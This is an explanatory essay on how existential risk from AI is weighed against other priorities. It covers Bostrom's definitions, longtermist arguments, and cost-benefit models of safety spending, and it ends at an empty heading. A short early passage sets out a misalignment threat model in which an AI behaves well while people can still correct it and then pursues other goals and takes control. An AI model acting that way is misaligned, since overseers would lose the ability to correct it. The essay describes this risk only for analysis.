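# How existential risk from AI is weighed against other priorities, and the case for acting early

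## What existential risk and macrostrategy mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012; published in *Global Policy* in 2013) gave the definition that later writers usually start from. It sets two conditions. The risk must be "pan-generational" in scope, meaning that it affects all or almost all future generations, and "crushing" in severity, meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. The Spanish flu and the two world wars killed tens of millions of people but do not meet the scope condition, because humanity recovered.

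Human extinction is the most obvious example of existential catastrophe, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that takes control of the world and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, as people now conserve giant pandas. This would be an existential catastrophe even though humans survive. By contrast, Bostrom counts it as an existential success if humanity flourishes for billions of years, achieves a good part of what it could have achieved, and dies out only when the universe runs out of usable energy.

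For Bostrom, extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes before technological maturity. A civilisation reaches maturity when it is close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. An existential catastrophe could take four forms. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity. It might survive but never get there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover ("permanent stagnation"). It might get there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair ("flawed realisation"), or get there in good shape and then ruin its prospects. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. If machines replaced people and carried on without any conscious experience, Bostrom would class the result as a flawed realisation.

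Any such definition depends on a judgement of value, which causes some problems. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On that definition, people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened, since the regime might yet fall. Helping a stranger across the road could also qualify, if it changed who was later born and one of those people became a permanent tyrant. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, though she does not claim to have a decisive argument for it. Roughly, an event counts if it greatly reduces the value we can reasonably expect the future to have.

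### How AI could cause one

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the routes to existential catastrophe by cause. One cause is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train the system on a measurable stand-in, and it may learn to satisfy the stand-in in ways they would reject. The system may also behave well while people can still correct it, then pursue other goals once it is strong enough to resist. If it then took control, people might never regain it.

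Misuse is a different route, in which the AI works as designed but people use it to do harm. For example, a small group could use it to design a pathogen, which once took a team of experts.

Humanity could also lose its influence gradually, without an AI going rogue or anyone intending harm. In this scenario, firms and governments hand decisions to AI because their competitors do. People come to depend on AI for work they used to do themselves, and whoever controls the systems gains power. These changes may become impossible to reverse, which writers in this field call lock-in. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to mix these causes.

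Most harm from AI would fall well short of existential. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. A pandemic engineered with AI might well be catastrophic in this sense without being existential. The distinction matters in practice because people can learn from a catastrophe they recover from.

### Where the field came from

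Macrostrategy is the study of which present choices most affect humanity's long-run future, and in what order to address them. Much of it is a search for what Bostrom calls crucial considerations, meaning facts or arguments that radically change how good a course of action looks. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, compares finding one to noticing that you have been holding the map upside down. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* gives an example. A spacefaring civilisation could use the universe's vast resources to create value, so every year of delay wastes an enormous amount. This seems a strong reason to hurry, but the same premises favour caution, because a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the potential value and a catastrophe on the way would lose all of it.

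Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, with money from James Martin and an initial term of three years. In its first years the institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 it set up a programme on AI governance, which left the university in 2021 and is now the Centre for the Governance of AI. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

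The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and declined in late 2023 to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg, who worked there and warns that his history is not unbiased, describes a slow suffocation by bureaucracy. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the milder wording of the institute's closing statement, "increasing administrative headwinds".

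By then other groups had taken up the institute's questions. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a research field and movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and put them into practice. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, and MacAskill brought together the movement's founding ideas in Oxford. In early work on global health, Ord showed that programmes differ so much in cost-effectiveness that a funder who fails to compare them can easily lose 99% of the good the money could have done. Effective altruists went on to compare whole causes in the same way, including existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a Global Priorities Project jointly with Bostrom's institute. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, brought these questions to academic philosophers, economists and psychologists from 2018 until it too closed in July 2025.

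Forethought, which calls itself an "AI macrostrategy research group", started work in mid-2024 and names the Future of Humanity Institute as an inspiration. MacAskill is one of its four founders. He told 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, that he sat in on the seminars for *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. Forethought mostly studies issues other than misalignment, such as the rights of digital beings, the control of automated armies and the division of resources in space. Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded.

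The claim that AI risk belongs among the world's priorities reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is narrower than Bostrom's position, because it mentions only extinction and places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above them.

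According to the evaluator METR's November 2026 measurements, public AI models can now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. Much of the public argument in December 2026 is about whether to slow AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a slowdown in September, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed a later plan from Anthropic's chief executive as "regulatory capture", Axios reported.

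### Tools for comparing priorities

Calling something a priority means comparing it with other uses of the same money and effort. The literature uses a few ideas, mostly from economics, to make this comparison.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. Arguments about existential risk rely heavily on expected value because they usually involve multiplying a small change in probability by a very large stake.

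A donor also needs to know the marginal value of a cause, meaning how much good the next dollar would do, which can differ greatly from the average so far. A vaccination campaign that has reached nearly every child may have done a great deal of good per dollar but have little use for another million. The usual reason is diminishing returns, which means that each extra unit of work tends to achieve less than the one before. The first ten researchers on a new problem can take the most promising questions, leaving the rest for the next hundred. Sandberg reports that the Future of Humanity Institute chose its topics on this basis and left many worthy ones to other people or to the future.

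Effective altruists often use the importance-tractability-neglectedness test, which breaks marginal value into three factors. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents, which is larger when spending is low. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

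If fully solving a problem would save a million lives, and 1% more spending would solve 0.1% of it, that extra spending would save 1,000 lives. If the world spends $10 million a year on the problem, the extra 1% costs $100,000, or $100 per life saved, but if it spends $10 billion, the extra 1% costs $100 million, or $100,000 per life saved. The test builds in diminishing returns here by assuming that a 1% increase achieves the same at either level of spending. This assumption is rough, and may be quite wrong for a new field with few people in it.

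One reason to expect existential risk to score well on neglectedness is that safety from extinction is a public good, so whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Bostrom adds that even a world government would get little of the benefit, because most of the people who gain have not been born.

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 5% as much as the same benefit today, and one a thousand years away for less than a trillionth. At such a rate the far future has almost no effect on the calculation, so the reason for discounting matters a lot. Some people hold that later welfare matters less. Others discount only for the chance that nobody will be around to benefit. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics (2006) did this with an extinction probability of 0.1% a year, which,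 as Bostrom notes, amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. A benefit a hundred years away then keeps about 90% of its weight.

The last tool is a distinction between two views of who counts. The impersonal view counts the value of all possible future lives, including those of people who may never exist. The person-affecting view counts only what is good or bad for particular people, which here means those now alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. On the person-affecting view, the second war is worse by roughly 80 million deaths at today's population. The impersonal view also counts every life that would have followed, and these could be most of the lives there would ever be.

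Both the impersonal view and the alternative give a reason to worry about AI, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people alive now. The two views differ over how much more than that is at stake. Some people do not think extinction would be bad overall. Greaves mentions those who give great weight to preventing suffering and those concerned about what humans do to other animals. She suggests that even they would probably count a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe.

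### Spending, safety work and the arrival of AI

People arguing about AI risk often conflate how much to spend on reducing it, when to do the safety work, and when advanced AI should arrive. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. This bears on how much effort the problem deserves, but not on whether a funder should spend this year or invest the money and spend it in ten years, when researchers may understand the systems better. Similarly, among people who want safety research to begin at once, some might want AI to come late so that the research has time to work, while others might want the research now because they expect AI soon and think it should come soon.

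People can try to change when superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Assadi list international agreements and limits on computing power among the ways to delay it and give humanity longer to deliberate. Whether delay is desirable depends a good deal on whose interests count. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) distinguish the hope that life from Earth "eventually" reaches its full potential from the hope that progress comes "soon enough" for people now alive to share in it. A long delay need not do much harm to the first hope, but it could be fatal to people alive today if superintelligence would bring medicine that stops ageing. Bostrom and colleagues observe that even someone who cares only about their own survival might prefer to put superintelligence off until they are close to death if they heavily discount the later years of their life, because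 its arrival may bring a brief period of higher risk.

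## The view that reducing existential risk comes first

### Why safety beats speed

The argument for putting existential risk first began as an argument about delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, a little more than live on Earth today, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. With lifespans of about a century, each century of delay would prevent about 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion every second.

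That cautious figure counts only biological people, but Bostrom also considers minds that run on computers. He assumes a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and estimates that a computer using the resources of one star could perform 10⁴², enough to run 10²⁵ minds at once. The loss then rises to about 10³⁸ lives a century. He puts little weight on the exact numbers because his argument only needs them to be huge.

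These figures leave out the chance that a catastrophe stops humanity from settling space at all. Taken alone, they imply that bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. That would seem to give utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, a strong reason to speed up technology.

If the settled future lasted a billion years and were about equally good throughout, delaying it by ten million years would lose 1% of its value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would gain 1% of that value in expectation, which would make up for the delay. Bostrom says one percentage point is worth a delay of *over* ten million years because galaxies last for billions of years. People could realistically delay space settlement only by years or decades. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it cuts the risk by a millionth of a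 percentage point.

The number of people around each star does not affect this trade, because it multiplies both sides. The trade depends on how long the future lasts, an empirical question, and on whether later lives count as much as earlier ones, a moral one. Bostrom thinks many non-utilitarians should reach the same conclusion, including those who care about noble character or meaningful relationships. They need only agree that a person's welfare matters just as much when many others are doing well, and that a benefit does not lose most of its value by coming late.

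Someone who counts only people now alive gets a less clear answer. In 2003, sudden extinction would have taken an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss Bostrom places in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. The stakes are higher if some of these people might live long enough to share in the settled universe, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below 1%. But they would have to survive until then, so someone who takes this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

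### Maxipok

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* with much smaller numbers. He set aside space settlement and computer minds, and assumed only that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation, more than were lost in the Second World War.

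The result of the multiplication depends on humanity otherwise surviving for the full billion years. Anyone who expects a different catastrophe to cause human extinction within a few centuries will get a far smaller answer. Some people also doubt that anyone should act on such small probabilities at all.

Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", follows from this arithmetic. An OK outcome is one without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers the rule as a way to set priorities when someone acts out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, so it doesn't cover personal choices such as a parent spending an evening with their children instead of working on biosecurity. He does not think it holds absolutely, since there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

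He also separates maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction entirely, so the worst case is always that everyone is about to die. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever is best on that assumption, which might well be to enjoy the time they have left. Under maxipok, they should consider how likely the catastrophe is and try to reduce that probability. Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, however good or mediocre, and *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects it for that reason.

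### Reasons that do not depend on counting future lives

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) says he turned to the subject reluctantly, after years of work on global health and poverty. He did so because he came to think that the risks to humanity's future were as urgent as present suffering and even more neglected. He also thought that future people might be less able than today's poorest people to protect themselves from harm we cause.

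Ord's main factual claim is that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine, and its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer, whose consent was required to fire it, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, that would have been enough, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard this one and refused. Ord draws some hope from the greatest risks being caused by human action, because people can then do something about them.

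*Ethics of existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists five moral grounds from Ord's book for reducing existential risk. Besides the future, these include the present, because an extinction event would kill everyone now alive. Ord also appeals to cosmic significance. If humans are the only beings in the universe who can understand and respond to reasons, nobody would be left to do so after they were gone.

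A less familiar argument is that a generation that allowed an existential catastrophe would fail in a duty to the people who came before it. People today owe their language, medicine and institutions to earlier generations, who also left projects that no single generation could finish. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2020) argue that even if everyone alive freely agreed to let humanity die out, this would wrong the forebears who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

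Elizabeth Finneron-Burns disputes this in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She doubts that anyone has a duty to make a past sacrifice more worthwhile. She also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from being brought into existence, which many of those unmoved by Bostrom's arithmetic deny. Kaczmarek and Beard answer the first objection by comparing a sacrifice to a trust. Whoever accepts its benefits, they argue, takes on a duty to get as much value from it as possible. The second objection seems harder to answer. If creating a happy person does that person no good, it is unclear why earlier generations' sacrifices would be less worthwhile if there were no more people.

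The remaining ground is what Ord calls civilisational virtue. He compares humanity to an adolescent with new powers and little patience. *Ethics of existential risk* quotes his remark that humanity's neglect of these risks shows "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom". The criticism would stand even if humanity were lucky enough to avoid catastrophe, just as a driver who races through a village at night is reckless even if nobody is on the road.

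These grounds let people with very different moral views agree that existential risk matters a great deal, but they give less support to the view that reducing it comes first. A duty to the dead has no obvious size, so a donor cannot use it to decide whether to give up a thousand malaria nets for a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) do try to establish the ranking in *The case for strong longtermism*. Their thesis covers the most important decisions people now face, which they take to include how a society or a donor spends money and which career a person chooses. They claim that in these decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now. They also claim that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

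For comparison, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then look for spending whose effects on the far future are worth more than that. Most effects fade, so they rely on what they call persistent states, conditions that the world tends to stay in once it reaches them. Extinction is one, since humans would not evolve a second time. Another is rule by a superintelligence with bad goals, or by a dictator with an AI police force and army who hands power to an AI successor. An action that makes the world less likely to settle into one of these states has effects that last as long as the state would have.

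The size of the benefit depends on how many people there will be. Greaves and MacAskill use the expected number, and unlikely but very large futures contribute most of it. If the alternative is ten billion people a century for a million years, a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by about a hundred, while a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future beings. They also calculate the benefit using 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The 10¹⁴ estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds. The table gives their estimates of the lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 spent in each area.

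| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Healthcare systems that limit pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Of the three causes, only AI beats bednets in every column. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% that they find typical of expert judgement. They then suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. A $100 donation is a ten-millionth of the billion, so it lowers the chance by one in a trillion. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that saves 100 lives in expectation.

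The AI row also has the weakest evidence behind it. The cost and findings of NASA's asteroid survey are known. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence, and the 1% is their own estimate. If the risk and the share prevented were both 0.001%, the same $100 would save 0.001 lives on the smallest population figure, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to hold all of these assumptions together but admit that this is contentious, and they name cost-effectiveness figures like these as one of the weakest points in their case.

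Proponents also want the conclusion to hold without total utilitarianism. Giving extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes, or to people who are badly off, tends to strengthen it. The conclusion is harder to defend to people who think it is no loss if happy people never come to exist, since they have little reason to prevent extinction beyond the harm to people already alive. But a huge population might exist even after an AI takeover, because the AI might fill the galaxy with conscious digital workers, or a dictator might want billions of followers. If a huge population exists with or without a takeover, what matters is how well those lives go, and on most theories it is better if they go better. The same reply applies to pessimists who expect the future to be bad overall, since they should still want it to be less bad.

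Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the argument fails on a theory that discounts later welfare even modestly just because it is later. They dismiss as implausible theories on which two futures containing different people cannot be compared. On the person-affecting view, what happens after everyone now alive has died has no weight, however many people it affects.

### From existential risk to AI

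Someone could accept all of this and still give their money to pandemic prevention. The moral premises apply to an engineered virus as much as to a misaligned AI, so the case for putting AI first has to rest mostly on facts. One moral question remains, because an AI takeover would be a smaller loss if the AIs that replaced people lived good lives.

One factual claim behind this view is that AI makes up a large share of total existential risk. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten.

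Work on a large risk may still achieve little per dollar, so advocates also argue that such work is neglected. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, only one major foundation had AI safety and policy as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Their argument depends on this neglect, and they say they are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects. The field has since grown (the British government's AI Security Institute did not exist then), so another dollar probably buys less than it did, unless new research opportunities have opened up just as fast. Work on other risks is neglected too. Wiblin and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

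The last claim is that aligned AI would reduce the other risks. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a friendly superintelligence could deflect asteroids, stop pandemics and oversee dangerous technologies. This affects the comparison mainly by reducing how much risk other work can prevent. Suppose that engineered pandemics carry a 3% chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, spread evenly, and that aligned AI will arrive in 20 years and end the danger. Pandemic work can then prevent at most 0.6 percentage points of risk, while the risk from AI is unchanged.

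This reasoning is weaker if AI is a long way off. It also assumes that AI won't first make the other risks worse, for example by helping a small group design a pathogen. If it does, the years before superintelligence might be the most dangerous ones for pandemics, and work on biosecurity could be worth more than the simple sum implies.

### Whether the present must sacrifice everything

If the future may contain 10²⁴ people, it is hard to see how any present need could compete. *Against longtermism*, an essay responding to a 2020 draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, warns that someone could use their reasoning to squash funding for any charitable cause "by fiddling with the numbers".

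Defenders reply that the argument concerns the next dollar at today's levels of spending. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case covers a small set of risks and decisions, and only the value of more work on those risks at the present margin. If a society spent much more, it would use up the best opportunities, and bednets might then do more good.

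How much diminishing returns weaken the case for prioritizing AI safety depends on how many lives are at stake. If the number is 10¹⁴, the return on AI safety has to fall by a factor of 4,000 to match that of bednets, which is conceivable. If it is 10²⁴, the factor is 40 trillion. Diminishing returns alone are unlikely to produce a fall that large unless extra spending almost entirely stops reducing the risk, so any limit on how much we should sacrifice for future people has to come mostly from ethics.

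Greaves and MacAskill do include limits of that kind. They distinguish what would be best from what people ought to do, and hold that a person ought to choose one of the best options when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. This principle leaves room for the views that parents may always save their own child and that torture is always wrong. It applies most clearly to a donor who has already decided how much to give and is choosing between causes. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) similarly hold that people are morally required to help because the benefits are large and the sacrifice is comparatively small.

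Greaves and MacAskill say less about how much a society should give up in total. They add nothing to the older debate about how much morality can demand, and observe only that if there is a cap on required sacrifice, rich countries are nowhere near it. That may well be right about spending today, but it leaves open where the cap is. They also answer the worry that a good enough future might excuse atrocities. They argue that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror, and that there is almost always a way to get a similar long-term benefit without doing anything so terrible.

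Some philosophers reject the principle about stakes. Andreas Mogensen does so in *Staking our future*, partly because policies that shape the distant future also change who will be born. If a better policy would have produced different people, it is hard to say whom the worse one wrongs. Other critics object to weighing the sum of tiny benefits to vast numbers of people against a large benefit to a few. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the principle extremely modest, since even moderate versions of rule-based ethics allow high enough stakes to override serious prohibitions.

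Greaves and MacAskill think these objections would rule out too much. Climate policy also changes who is born, and most of the expected damage from climate change falls on people not yet born, but governments clearly ought to act on it. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any particular person, but may still have had a duty to go. They concede that neither example involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, so choosing between the near and the far future may be different.

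## The view that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies large spending

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still want governments to spend heavily on AI risk. Human extinction would kill about 340 million Americans, and American agencies already consider it worth spending more than $10 million to save one of them. Economists who hold this view apply the same calculation to extinction that officials use for rollover crashes and arsenic in drinking water.

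### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to avoid small risks that together amount to one expected death. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses that this does not put a price on any particular person.

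US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by measuring how much extra people earn in dangerous jobs. An executive order requires an economic analysis of new federal rules, and the agency multiplies the number of lives a rule should save by the value of each. If that value is $10 million, saving 200 lives justifies costs of up to $2 billion. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

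These numbers are less reliable than they look. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* points out that the EPA had adjusted its figure for inflation and income but had not updated it with new research since 1997. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* explains that the measure also applies only to small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $100,000, which may be more than they earn in a year, to avoid a 1% risk. Arguments about extinction often involve risks of about 1%.

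### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the response to Covid-19. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans cut back economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

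Jones says the analogy has many limits, including that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier adds that people who stayed home mainly protected themselves, while a country that pays to prevent extinction protects every other country too.

The model itself is about a choice between consumption and safety. A typical person spends part of their income on reducing the risk ("mitigation") and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, which lasts about ten years, a one-off catastrophe either kills everyone or does not happen. Spending more makes it less likely but leaves less to enjoy in the meantime. The best amount is the one at which another dollar would do equally much good either way. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, this gives:

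*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year.

Jones first uses numbers he considers cautious. He supposes that 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk by 0.01% of its size, to 0.9999%. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 implies that society should spend at least about 1.8% of GDP.

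A fuller answer depends on how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1%, and half of that risk would remain however much was spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

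Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

The best amount to spend can be zero if the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. In these cases, even the first dollar does less good as mitigation than as consumption, and later dollars achieve still less. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, this happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

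### Whether the model's sums add up

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the spending.

Jones's equation seems to mix units, because it includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If it subtracted all ten, the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline would be zero. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person.

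With this correction, the model still gives Jones's percentages, but for risks ten times as large. The best share to spend is 8.3% if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, so people who accept those estimates can keep his conclusion. To reach it, people who think the risk is 1% would need to believe that spending is more effective than he assumes. The result of the shorter calculation also falls, from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year over a decade.

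His simplest estimate values a life at $10 million, so a person should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. But this is the most society should pay to remove the entire risk, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Shulman and Thornley's cheaper package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley call for much less spending. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and take most of their probabilities from Ord. He estimated the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if it is constant. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance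 of dying in a car crash.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, stronger nuclear agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

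At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut and less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

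The result supports the package as a whole better than it supports spending on AI. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, and most of the rest is for pandemics, so the package could still pass the test even if the AI work achieved nothing.

### A limited role for longtermism

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out of their cost-benefit analysis. They think a government that followed the argument from future lives would go too far, accepting extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, or pay researchers large salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would not tolerate such a policy for long, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing it on them.

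They argue that relying on cost-benefit analysis would mean giving up little reduction in existential risk. The most promising ways to reduce that risk already pass a cost-benefit test because they also save many people alive today. Further spending achieves less, partly because measures overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other lowers it by only 0.25 percentage points more.

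Some projects would do a lot for the distant future but little for people now, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists may try to persuade the public to pay for these. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such projects. They want longtermists to commit to asking governments for no more than the public is willing to fund, since people may otherwise worry about what longtermists would do with power.

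Basing catastrophe spending on ordinary cost-benefit analysis seems a sensible way to make policy in a democracy. Shulman and Thornley's claim that it would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy is harder to check, because it depends on how quickly the returns to further spending diminish, and they support their view of that mainly with examples. Their argument also doesn't settle what a private donor should do, since a donor doesn't need voters' consent.

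### What a billion dollars buys

Nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes, and published guesses differ greatly. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first billion lowers it by about one in nine million. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, spending on AI pays for itself if each billion lowers the risk by about one in 650,000. Spending would easily meet that threshold on Greaves and MacAskill's guess but fall far short of it on Jones's.

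A government could narrow this range by funding some research and seeing what it achieves. But researchers can much more easily observe whether a method makes today's models behave better than whether it makes extinction less likely. This is a reason to treat precise percentages of GDP with caution, but not a reason to spend nothing.

### Several catastrophes at once

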